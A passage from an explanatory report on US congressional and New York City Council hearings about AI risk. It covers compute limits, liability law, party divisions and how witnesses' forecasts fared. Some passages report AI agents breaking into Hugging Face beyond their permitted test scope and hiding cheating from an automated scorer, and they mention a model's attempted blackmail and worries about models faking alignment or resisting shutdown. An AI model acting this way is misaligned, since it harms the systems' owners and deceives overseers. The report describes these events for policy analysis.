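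The limit would therefore delay automated research without preventing it. Kokotajlo estimated about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, so on his forecast a two-year delay would matter a great deal. A government that wanted a longer slowdown would have to lower the percentage over time or cap research compute at a fixed amount.

A percentage would also favour the largest companies. A company with 1,000 units could use 100 for research, as much as a smaller rival's entire supply. Every company would also have a reason to expand its customer business, since each 10 units added for customers would allow roughly one more for research.

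To enforce the limit, a government would first need to know how much compute each company has, including rented chips, chips in other countries and chips belonging to partners that do research for the company. It would also need to know how heavily the company uses them. Otherwise, a company could meet the limit by buying old chips and leaving them switched off, because idle chips would still count toward its total.

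Sorting the work into categories would be more difficult. Training a large new model would clearly count as research and development, and answering a customer's question would not. But when a company's own engineers ask an AI agent to improve its training code, the job may look just like a customer's software work. A project that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, which Kokotajlo wanted to encourage, or as product development. Inspectors would need records showing who ordered each large job and what it was for, and would have to check samples of them against the data centres' own logs. It would also help if employees could safely report false labels.

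Kokotajlo suggested judging the policy by its results. If companies really slowed down, he said, the trend in their progress towards automated research would bend downwards. Outsiders can't see that trend from released models alone, because the companies use more capable ones internally. METR later studied Anthropic's progress from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed some of the key findings before publication. The study suggests that evaluators with deep access can estimate the trend, though such a wide range would make it hard to prove that a company had broken a rule.

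Kokotajlo's two requests depend on each other. His figure of around half came from outside estimates, so Congress could not set a sensible limit until companies disclosed how they divide their compute. He told senators that the government should intervene, but in his spoken statement he did not say which agency would act, under what law or with what penalties. Several senators feared that slowing American companies would help China. LaCasse reports that Kokotajlo's plan might slow Chinese developers too, which makes sense if they rely partly on copying American models.

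### Ohm: make companies pay without proof of intent

Paul Ohm, the law professor on the panel, asked what the law could do after an agent had caused harm. He thought criminal law had a role, but pointed out that hacking statutes often require prosecutors to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders.

The Hugging Face attack shows the difficulty, because nobody clearly had both the intent to break in and the legal responsibility for it. If an employee had broken into the company to find out how a test worked, a prosecutor could use her messages to prove intent. The agents also left messages in which they recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but a court cannot convict software. The people who launched the agents intended them to attack practice programs, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they wanted a break-in at Hugging Face.

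Civil law gives victims more options. Ohm said they might sue under state laws on negligence and faulty products, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive business practices. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for adapting old principles to new situations. But he told Liu that relying on it would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better.

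One such case began the day before the hearing, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer access law. The group asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

Ohm recommended that Congress amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that consumers could sue the developer or user of an agent that carried out a cyberattack. He wanted strict liability when an agent causes serious physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage it causes even if it was neither careless nor ill-intentioned. Courts already apply this rule to some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

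The argument for strict liability is partly about who has the evidence. To prove negligence, a victim must show that the company took less care than it reasonably should have, but no settled standard exists for isolating AI agents during a test, and the company holds the records. A hypothetical safeguard that costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1% would save $20 million on average, so it would be worth buying. But if victims can prove fault in only one case out of four, the safeguard would save the company just $5 million, and the company would do better financially without it. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay in every case, so it would have reason to buy the safeguard.

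Under this rule, a company would have to pay even after taking every sensible precaution, which might discourage developers, especially small ones, from making useful products. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them and a lawsuit comes too late to prevent them. Kokotajlo aimed his proposals at such disasters.

Ohm's version might not have covered the July incident, because the public accounts report no injuries or deaths and Hugging Face would have to argue that a website for sharing models is critical infrastructure. Hawley planned a bill that would instead make developers liable for reckless design. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known danger, so a case over the Hugging Face attack might depend on when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, which METR's investigators had not determined.

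### Gaudette: help small utilities defend themselves

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, said AI made attacks on such systems faster and easier, though it was not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. In one case, an AI system guided an attacker towards the network that ran a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed the default passwords on its equipment.

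Many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well. Gaudette asked Congress to update the laws that let companies and the government share information about attacks, and to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack. Graham had requested similar measures in 2025. They would help against a rogue agent as well as a human attacker.

### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October

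Five days later, Kokotajlo testified again, before the New York City Council, which cannot write national rules for AI developers. Its hearings are not part of the congressional record.

Two other former frontier-lab researchers appeared with Kokotajlo, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Coxon warned that people could lose control of advanced AI if companies kept developing it as they were. Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind, said misaligned AI might eventually be a greater threat than China's AI ambitions, and that the United States could be "racing to build" its own adversary. Kokotajlo again asked for more transparency and slower development.

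Unlike the Senate subcommittee, the council also heard from the companies. Senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Council officials pressed them on whether they could quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, criticised the industry's reliance on voluntary safeguards. Alice Friend of Google said she supported a comprehensive federal framework, which only Congress could create.

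The council had used its power to compel witnesses. RTTNews reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "was also subpoenaed", which suggests that the other companies were too. SpaceXAI did not attend. Hawley had invited Altman but had not subpoenaed him.

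## How did members of Congress respond?

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were the only two members who spoke at all four of the main Senate hearings on AI risk, so their views are the easiest to follow over time. Blumenthal worried mainly about jobs at first and later came to worry about machines nobody could control. Hawley cared most about the power of large companies throughout, and he saw rogue agents as another reason to make those companies pay for the harm they cause. Most other members asked about harms voters already knew, such as fraud and fake election videos. By 2026, several of them objected that strict rules might let China take the lead.

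### Blumenthal: from lost jobs to loss of control

Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording of an AI copy of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud among the harms of AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he then called the loss of millions of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

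He reminded Altman of an earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman's answer was about jobs rather than extinction. He said that government would have to do most of the work to soften the effect, but that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be" (CNN, 2023).

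Ten weeks later, after reading the written statements of Russell, Bengio and Amodei, Blumenthal told them that their testimony reinforced people's nightmares about AI. He now named human extinction as a possible danger, though he still counted job losses among the worst. He wanted an agency that would both write rules and fund research into countermeasures, for example against a system "programmed to resist any turning off".

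Blumenthal sometimes went further than the witnesses. He combined their separate forecasts into a more alarming one when he told them they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei's forecast of two to three years was for AI helping people carry out biological attacks, and he expected risks from fully autonomous models to come later, though perhaps not much later. Blumenthal still did not support a pause in AI development, which he said would not happen because companies were in a gold rush.

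By September 2024, Blumenthal was saying that AI as smart as people could deceive them, manipulate them and hide facts from them. At the end of that month's hearing, he asked the witnesses when such AI might arrive. In Hendrix's transcript, Saunders puts the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. Harris thought the date might not matter much to Congress, because researchers worried about extinction wanted the same measures he wanted for present harms. Blumenthal agreed, saying that AI was already causing harm and that getting it wrong would be so disastrous that Congress should act at once, whatever the date.

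Blumenthal was still asking for binding rules in September 2026. At the White House the day before the Rogue AI hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". According to Krishnan, Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

### Hawley: from corporate power to rogue agents

In May 2023, Sen. Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), has election integrity and company liability in its headline. In July, he listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities for legislation. He described "the true nightmare" as a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves.

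Hawley spent his first round of questions in July on who owned Anthropic. Amodei agreed that press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10% of the company sounded broadly correct. Hawley then asked whether Anthropic planned to build its chatbot, Claude, into Google's search engine, where it might help Google hold people's attention and sell them things. In a later round, he raised a newspaper report that workers in Kenya had earned an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT.

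None of this addressed Amodei's warning about biological weapons. When Amodei said that Anthropic trained Claude to follow ethical principles, Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. That is a serious objection to treating alignment as a complete solution, because a system that does what its owner wants can still harm other people.

Hawley used the 2024 hearing to test what executives had promised him. He asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. She said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed, and that she had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right.

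Hawley's letter to Altman in September 2026 cited researchers who warned that AI might kill everyone. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said at the hearing three weeks later that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He also rejected proposals that he said would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them help write their own rules. The harms he described were an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank.

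Between 2023 and 2026, the danger Hawley described changed more than the remedy he proposed. In July 2023 he called the right to sue AI companies "absolutely critical", and he had already introduced a bill with Blumenthal to protect it. In 2026 he wanted people to be able to sue companies whose agents cause damage, and he wanted to make clear that prosecutors could use hacking laws against them. This approach let him act on the warnings without deciding whether the worst of them were true, though it would do little about a catastrophe that left no one to sue.

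A few other members asked directly about loss of control. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Toner in 2024 whether AI that can act on its own poses different threats from AI that only thinks. At the House hearing on China in June 2025, Nathaniel Moran asked Beall for a red line, and Neal Dunn asked Clark whether Claude's attempt at blackmail should worry him.

### Elections, children, privacy and music

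Altman's first hearing lasted just under three hours, and Tech Brew (2023) lists jobs, advertising, elections, legal liability and music among its subjects. Particular senators kept raising the same subjects in later hearings. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for election law, asked about faked videos of candidates in both July 2023 and September 2024. She thought a small label at the end of a video was not enough. Russell suggested a large red frame around any machine-generated image. Klobuchar also relayed small banks' fears that criminals would copy a granddaughter's voice to ask her grandmother for money.

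Blackburn spoke for Nashville's musicians, asking how artists would earn a living if AI could imitate their work. She said that the country singer Martina McBride had tried to build a playlist on Spotify and had to refresh it 13 times before a song by a woman came up. Blackburn also asked how a federal law might protect people's data. In 2024, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. He told the witnesses that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about", and that he often did not either.

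Members of both parties explained their concern by pointing to social media. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act on it in time, and Hawley noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta were involved again. Blackburn, who had investigated social media's harms for nearly four years, argued that nobody had designed it to harm children, yet people had used it in ways its makers never expected. Safety researchers similarly warned that a developer's good intentions do not make a product safe, but they were discussing systems that did not exist yet.

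A senator who asked about fake videos was not necessarily dismissing the larger warnings, and some measures would help with both. Licensing and liability could cover a chatbot that defames someone as well as a model that helps make a weapon. Other measures would not help with the larger risks. For example, labeling political advertisements would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer.

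### How many questions were about catastrophe?

The July 2023 hearing is a good test because all three witnesses came to warn about severe risks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record contains 22 questions, excluding rhetorical ones and Blumenthal's invitation to make closing comments. Each subject a senator raised counts as one question, regardless of how many follow-ups it had or how many witnesses were asked. A question counts as catastrophic if it was about AI escaping human control or helping to cause mass deaths.

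| Subject | Questions | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: defences against superhuman AI, ways to shut systems down, early AI agents, experts to test for biological dangers | 4 | Blumenthal |
| Partly about catastrophic risk: foreign rivals and international cooperation, reporting of incidents, open models | 3 | Blumenthal |
| Elections and scams | 3 | Klobuchar 2, Blumenthal 1 |
| Privacy, personal data, likenesses and creative work | 4 | Blackburn 2, Klobuchar 1, Hawley 1 |
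| Company ownership, Google Search and overseas labour | 3 | Hawley |
| Chip supply and Taiwan | 1 | Hawley |
| Regulation in general, lawsuits and researchers' access to data | 4 | One each |

By this count, 4 of the 22 questions (18%) were clearly about catastrophic risk, or 7 (32%) including doubtful cases. Dividing the subjects more finely, into 26 questions, would lower those shares to 15% and 27%. Blumenthal asked all seven, so without him senators might not have asked the three witnesses directly about the danger they had come to discuss.

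The count does not measure how long each subject took. Witnesses could also bring up catastrophe themselves, as Amodei did when Hawley asked what Congress should do immediately. The share probably varied between hearings, since it depended heavily on one senator.

Questions are also weak evidence of what a member believes. Blumenthal's first question in July 2023 was about elections, although he had just compared the warnings about AI to a siren. He explained that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. Someone who heard only the question might have concluded that he cared little about superhuman AI.

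A member may also ask a question so that a witness will repeat a point the member already likes. In 2024, Hawley told Toner that her written argument about China was important and helpful, and asked her to explain it, which shows that he wanted other people to hear it. His refusal in 2026 to say whether AI threatened humanity is better evidence of his view, because he addressed the point directly. Silence is even weaker evidence than a question. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, attended a hearing in July 2023 and asked nothing, and the record contains no explanation.

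### "We're not going to see China pause"

The most common argument against strict rules at the September 2026 hearing was that they would apply only to American companies. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, acknowledged people's fears about AI and supported stronger safeguards, but said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". According to Roll Call, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said several times that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", so the United States had to stay competitive.

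Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the full committee, shared part of this worry. He said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down might put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. On this view, a limit that only one country observes might not make anyone safer, because the other could still build the dangerous system and would also gain an economic and military advantage.

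The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had focused its June 2025 hearing, subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", on the same concern. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, raised with Clark the possible trade-off between safety and speed. But not all committee members treated competition as a reason to avoid rules. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark about mandatory outside checks.

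Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the assumption about China. According to Liu's account of the September 2026 hearing, Gallego asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controlled so closely. Beijing has a strong motive to prevent that, but a government can censor chatbots while letting its laboratories and armed forces develop AI as fast as they can. It can also lose control of agents without meaning to. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted them to.

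Earlier witnesses had argued that China was not close enough to justify inaction. In July 2023, Russell described sitting on a panel that gave awards to 50 leading Chinese AI start-ups. He thought about 40 of them sold mainly to the state security services, and said China was strong at recognising faces and voices but much weaker at reasoning and planning. A year later, Toner called competition with China an "all-purpose excuse" for avoiding regulation. These assessments came before DeepSeek's R1, whose updated version was only about six months behind in most of Anthropic's tests. Anyone making the same argument in 2026 would have needed newer evidence.

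Saunders's answer to Blumenthal did not depend on the size of the gap. If a foreign government steals a powerful model from an American company, he said, each country will fear what the other might do with it. He did not think the United States could keep a lead "without being really careful about security". On that view, rules that force companies to protect their models would help the country compete, even if they slowed researchers down a little.

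Toner also argued that some rules might help American companies sell AI. She cited surveys in which people were less willing to use a product if its description mentioned AI, and said that light regulation could increase their trust. That may be true of consumer products, but the argument applies less to military systems or to research inside the companies.

Much of the disagreement depends on which rule a senator has in mind. Ernst was arguing against a pause, and Kokotajlo's proposal to cut the computing power used for AI research would also deliberately slow companies. The objection has some force against both, unless China slows down too. It is much weaker against Painter's request that companies report incidents, which would take some staff time and cause some embarrassment but would barely affect how fast they could build models.

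Senators could worry about China and still support regulation. In July 2023, Hawley asked about banning Chinese parts from the AI supply chain and about what would happen to chip production if China invaded Taiwan, but he also wanted to make American companies liable for harm.

### Who came, and how the parties divided

Far more senators attended the May 2023 hearing than any of the others. The 2023 figures come from the printed attendance lists. The September 2024 figures count only senators who spoke, and the September 2026 figures count only senators whom reporters mentioned, so both may miss some who attended.

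| Hearing | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 9 | 4 |
| July 2023 | 3 | 2 |
| September 2024 | 4 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 4 | 4 |

Nine of the subcommittee's eleven members attended the May 2023 hearing, along with four other senators, including Dick Durbin, the chair of the full Judiciary Committee, and Lindsey Graham, its senior Republican. Altman's fame, six months after ChatGPT launched, probably explains some of the turnout. Only five senators attended the July hearing. Two Republican members of the subcommittee, Mike Lee and John Cornyn, are on neither 2023 attendance list and did not speak at the September 2024 hearing.

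Members who missed a hearing were not necessarily indifferent, however. Blumenthal said that many senators were flying back to Washington on the day of the July hearing, and that his own plane had landed less than an hour before it began. In 2024, Blackburn was moving between several hearings, and Blumenthal stepped out to vote. Members could also submit questions in writing. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, is not on the May 2023 attendance list, but he sent Altman questions and received answers.

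In 2023, some senators besides Blumenthal and Hawley seemed open to regulation. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) reports that Durbin and Graham discussed the merits of a national AI regulator. Blumenthal said in July that the hearing had shown "bipartisan unanimity" about the need for federal guidance, but he was describing a handful of senators who had chosen to attend and had agreed only on a general aim. In September 2024, Durbin welcomed Harris's praise for the regulatory framework Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted. Blumenthal thanked Durbin for his support but said he would not hold him to a bill whose text was not yet ready.

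Narrower measures won support more easily. Blumenthal noted that the Senate had approved the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on social media, by 91 votes to 3, and he hoped for similar support on AI. At the same hearing, Klobuchar complained that even two bills on AI in elections were stuck. They had passed her committee, but she said Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, had a problem with them.

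Some members had doubts about regulation that were unrelated to China. Durbin, a Democrat, was sympathetic but asked whether the government could regulate an industry without technical staff to match it. He had also said in 2023 that the Senate was designed to slow decisions down, which made it poorly suited to fast-changing technology. Kennedy did not say he opposed the proposals, but he tested them by asking what good a licence would do and why existing laws on contracts and injuries were not adequate. At the May 2025 hearing, Ted Cruz objected to making developers get government approval in advance, as he said Europe did.

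By September 2026, the parties had moved further apart. Roll Call reported that Democrats on Hawley's subcommittee focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, while most of its Republicans stayed closer to President Trump, who opposed new regulation. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said people increasingly understood that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough. Hawley agreed with the Democrats that the law had to bind companies, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

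Some senators did not fit this division. Peters shared the Republicans' concern about China, and Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses how Congress might legislate on sharing information and reporting incidents. The strongest demand for restraint came from two members outside the subcommittee, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who proposed that month to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Casar complained that the technology was "less regulated than the average food truck", according to Common Dreams.

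## Were the witnesses accurate and disinterested?

Most of the witnesses' dated forecasts were still open in early December 2026. None had clearly failed, partly because the witnesses had hedged them heavily. The most important one to come due was Amodei's forecast that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks, and the evidence supports only part of it.

The table below lists the main forecasts. The quotations come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of July 2023, Saunders's written statement and Hendrix's transcript of September 2024, Clark's House testimony of 2025 and Kokotajlo's spoken statement of September 2026. "Undecided" means the date has passed but the evidence does not settle the matter.

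| Witness | Forecast | Hedge | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" for large biological attacks in two to three years | "a substantial risk" | July 2025 to July 2026 | Undecided |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Risks from "truly autonomous models" will come later than that | "might not be a whole lot more" | No date | Early signs in 2026 |
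| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI "within a few years or decades" | "could be" | No firm date | Not yet due |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI "in as little as three years" | "plausible" | September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years | "at least a 10% chance" | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Clark, June 2025 | AI like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Companies might be able to build it | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
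| Hammond, September 2025 | Agents will complete tasks that take a full working day | Assumes METR's trend continues | May to November 2026 | Borne out, on Painter's account |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Companies will automate AI research | "about 50% chance" | End of 2028 | Not yet due |

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Amodei gave two versions of this forecast on the same day. In his written testimony, he said the danger would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", but he left out that condition when he spoke. He later told Hawley that Congress should "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

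If companies add safeguards and no attack follows, he may still have been right about what the models could do without them. A fair test of his claim therefore has to use models with their safeguards switched off.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run from June to August 2025, about two years after Amodei spoke. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants had no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that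 included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the group completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

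So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the actual rates, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. On the main measure, their results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

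A trial with beginners also can't settle Amodei's claim that AI would widen the range of people able to carry out an attack, because many of those people might already have scientific training. The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. A trained biologist might have caught the errors and needed the AI for only one or two difficult points.

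Suppose that 1,000 people can already carry out every step of an attack and that 50,000 trained biologists each lack one piece of specialist knowledge. If AI supplied that piece to a tenth of the biologists, the number of capable people would rise to 6,000, but a trial with beginners would not detect the increase.

In July 2023, Blumenthal had already contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts as testers with another company that, he said, had basically used graduate students. Amodei did not want to criticise other companies, but agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise.

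In other ways the trial may have made the work look easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or join the separate steps into one project. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

The trial covers only the beginning of Amodei's two-to-three-year window, so the evidence for the rest comes mainly from the companies. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk as a precaution, though it had no firm proof that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that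 the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Both companies were rating their own products, and Amodei, who had made the forecast, was Anthropic's chief executive.

Amodei was right that the danger would grow, and roughly right about when developers would start to treat it as serious. But there is no good public evidence that AI could supply "all the missing pieces" by July 2026, or that many more people could carry out a large attack. Helping a well-resourced group is a smaller change than enabling people who previously had no chance of carrying one out.

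His condition about safeguards was also only partly met. Anthropic had added some to its own models by 2023, but DeepSeek's updated R1 still answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons in 2025.

The witnesses disagreed about when AI systems first showed signs of biological weapons risk. Amodei reported such signs in July 2023. Fourteen months later, Saunders called OpenAI's o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk". He may have been using a stricter standard or thinking only of OpenAI's models, but he did not say so.

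### When AGI might arrive

The AGI forecasts are harder to judge because the witnesses defined AGI differently. Saunders used OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Russell's definition required machines to match or exceed people in every relevant way, while Toner's required only AI roughly as smart as a human. A system better than people at most paid jobs but worse at raising a child would meet OpenAI's definition but not Russell's.

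Bengio's range for when AI would reach human level was so wide that almost any date before mid-century would fit it. He was most worried about this happening within about five years, or by about July 2028, but he did not say how likely that was.

Toner gave no date of her own but reported the dates that insiders expected, the earliest of which was one to three years away. Later remarks by company heads support her account. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, published by Toner's research centre, CSET, quotes three company heads. Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Altman expected AGI during "this president's term", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away.

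The deadline for Saunders's 10% estimate is unclear. He was describing what he thought when he decided to leave OpenAI, which he did in February 2024, so the three years may end before September 2027. He also said it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years, so if nothing catastrophic becomes possible by the end of 2027, that will match what he considered most likely.

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo's 50% will score 0.25 whether or not companies automate AI research by the end of 2028. A forecast of exactly 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. A single result is therefore weak evidence of whether someone forecasts well. Congress would need dozens of forecasts from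 the same witness, with clear definitions and dates, but most witnesses gave one or two.

### Misuse, deception and unreadable reasoning

Warnings about misuse and deception have more evidence behind them. Nine days after his Senate testimony, Bengio told a federal advisory group that misuse of AI might directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Just over two years later, in September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude. The campaign supports his warning about national security, though most of the attempted break-ins failed. It did not target an election, so it doesn't support his warning about democracy.

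In 2024, Saunders warned that future systems might manipulate the people supervising them or "hide misbehavior until deployed". The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this. The agents hid their cheating from an automated scorer, but nobody has shown that they planned to behave well until OpenAI released them.

The evidence on whether models' reasoning is becoming less readable is mixed. Kokotajlo, judging his own earlier prediction, told senators that the "golden era" in which people could follow a model's chain of thought seemed to be ending, "as I predicted it would". Hobbhahn's example of a model that did not reason entirely in English supports him, but the Hugging Face investigators could still rely on reading the chain of thought in the summer of 2026.

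Kokotajlo quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as saying that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". This warning is especially difficult to test because misbehaviour would suggest an alignment problem, while good behaviour would not count against the warning. A better test would be for one team to secretly train a harmful goal into a model and for another team to look for it. If the second team succeeded less often as models improved, that would support the warning without assuming that good behaviour is a disguise.

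### Did companies ask for rules that would help them?

In July 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control. He wanted people to be able to sue AI companies directly, so that enforcement would not depend entirely on an agency that industries might win over, and all three witnesses nodded.

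Companies can also benefit from rules that hurt their competitors more. If safety tests cost $20 million for each model, they add 2% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on training, but 50% if the company spends $40 million. The larger company might support the tests even if they did little for safety.

Some of Amodei's requests would have helped Anthropic in this way. The company had already promised at the White House to do some of the testing he wanted to make compulsory. Amodei wrote that it was already adopting the security practices it recommended to others, so a law would probably have cost Anthropic less than it cost a rival that had not started. In his written testimony, he suggested requiring tests "for all models", with no exception for small developers. The chip export controls that Anthropic repeatedly requested would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

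In Amodei's defense, he asked for costly requirements on his own company too, including strict cybersecurity standards and tests that could keep its models off the market. Companies with the most capable models would be most likely to fail tests for dangerous abilities. He was also gentler on small developers at the hearing than in his written testimony.

Both accounts can be true, since a rule can make the public safer and also suit the company that proposes it. Senators could have checked by asking how much each proposal would cost Anthropic and its rivals, but nobody did. Hawley asked about ownership instead, and Amodei replied that Google had no seats on Anthropic's board and that its investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. Amodei's written testimony had not mentioned Google's stake, so this information entered the record only because Hawley asked.

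A company might also support a federal law because it would be cheaper than obeying many state laws. In *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, Harris says that without federal rules, developers "will end up tied up in court" over 50 different sets of requirements. He meant this as a reason for companies to welcome regulation, but it is equally a reason for Congress to check whether a company wants a strong federal law or just wants to eliminate the state laws.

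By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Kokotajlo's test of a slowdown was a visible bend in the trend towards automated AI research, and he meant it to show whether such promises were regulatory capture as well. This is a better test than a public statement. But if the leading companies all slowed down under the same rules, they might still keep their lead over newcomers, so a real slowdown could also benefit them commercially.

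### What former employees and researchers disclosed

Former employees had no product to sell, but some may have had shares in the company they criticised. Criticism from any who still owned shares is more credible because testifying could have cost them money, while any who had lost their shares might have held a grudge.

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which meant giving up millions of dollars in equity, according to a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He may have kept the equity, since Altman later denied that OpenAI had ever taken back earned equity. His willingness to lose a large sum in order to speak is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecasts were accurate. His spoken statement to the Senate explained why he had resigned but did not mention his equity.

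Saunders's written statement included the open letter asking companies not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". He did not say whether he still held OpenAI shares or had any other such benefit.

Legal exposure is more likely to make witnesses leave things out than exaggerate. Toner, for example, could cite only press reports because of her duty of confidentiality. The signatories of the open letter said some of them feared retaliation. Senators could not tell from the testimony how much these witnesses felt unable to say.

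Employers and funders can also give witnesses an interest in what they testify about. Toner disclosed her post at Georgetown and her years on OpenAI's board, and said her views were her own. She did not name her research centre's funders. House disclosure rules did not apply to her Senate testimony, and they would not have covered grants from private American donors.

Kokotajlo told senators that he led a small research nonprofit but did not say who funded it. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose website had about a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours. His reputation therefore depends partly on forecasts like the ones he gave the Senate. Painter's organisation, METR, had accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its investigation, and the investigators disclosed this in their report.

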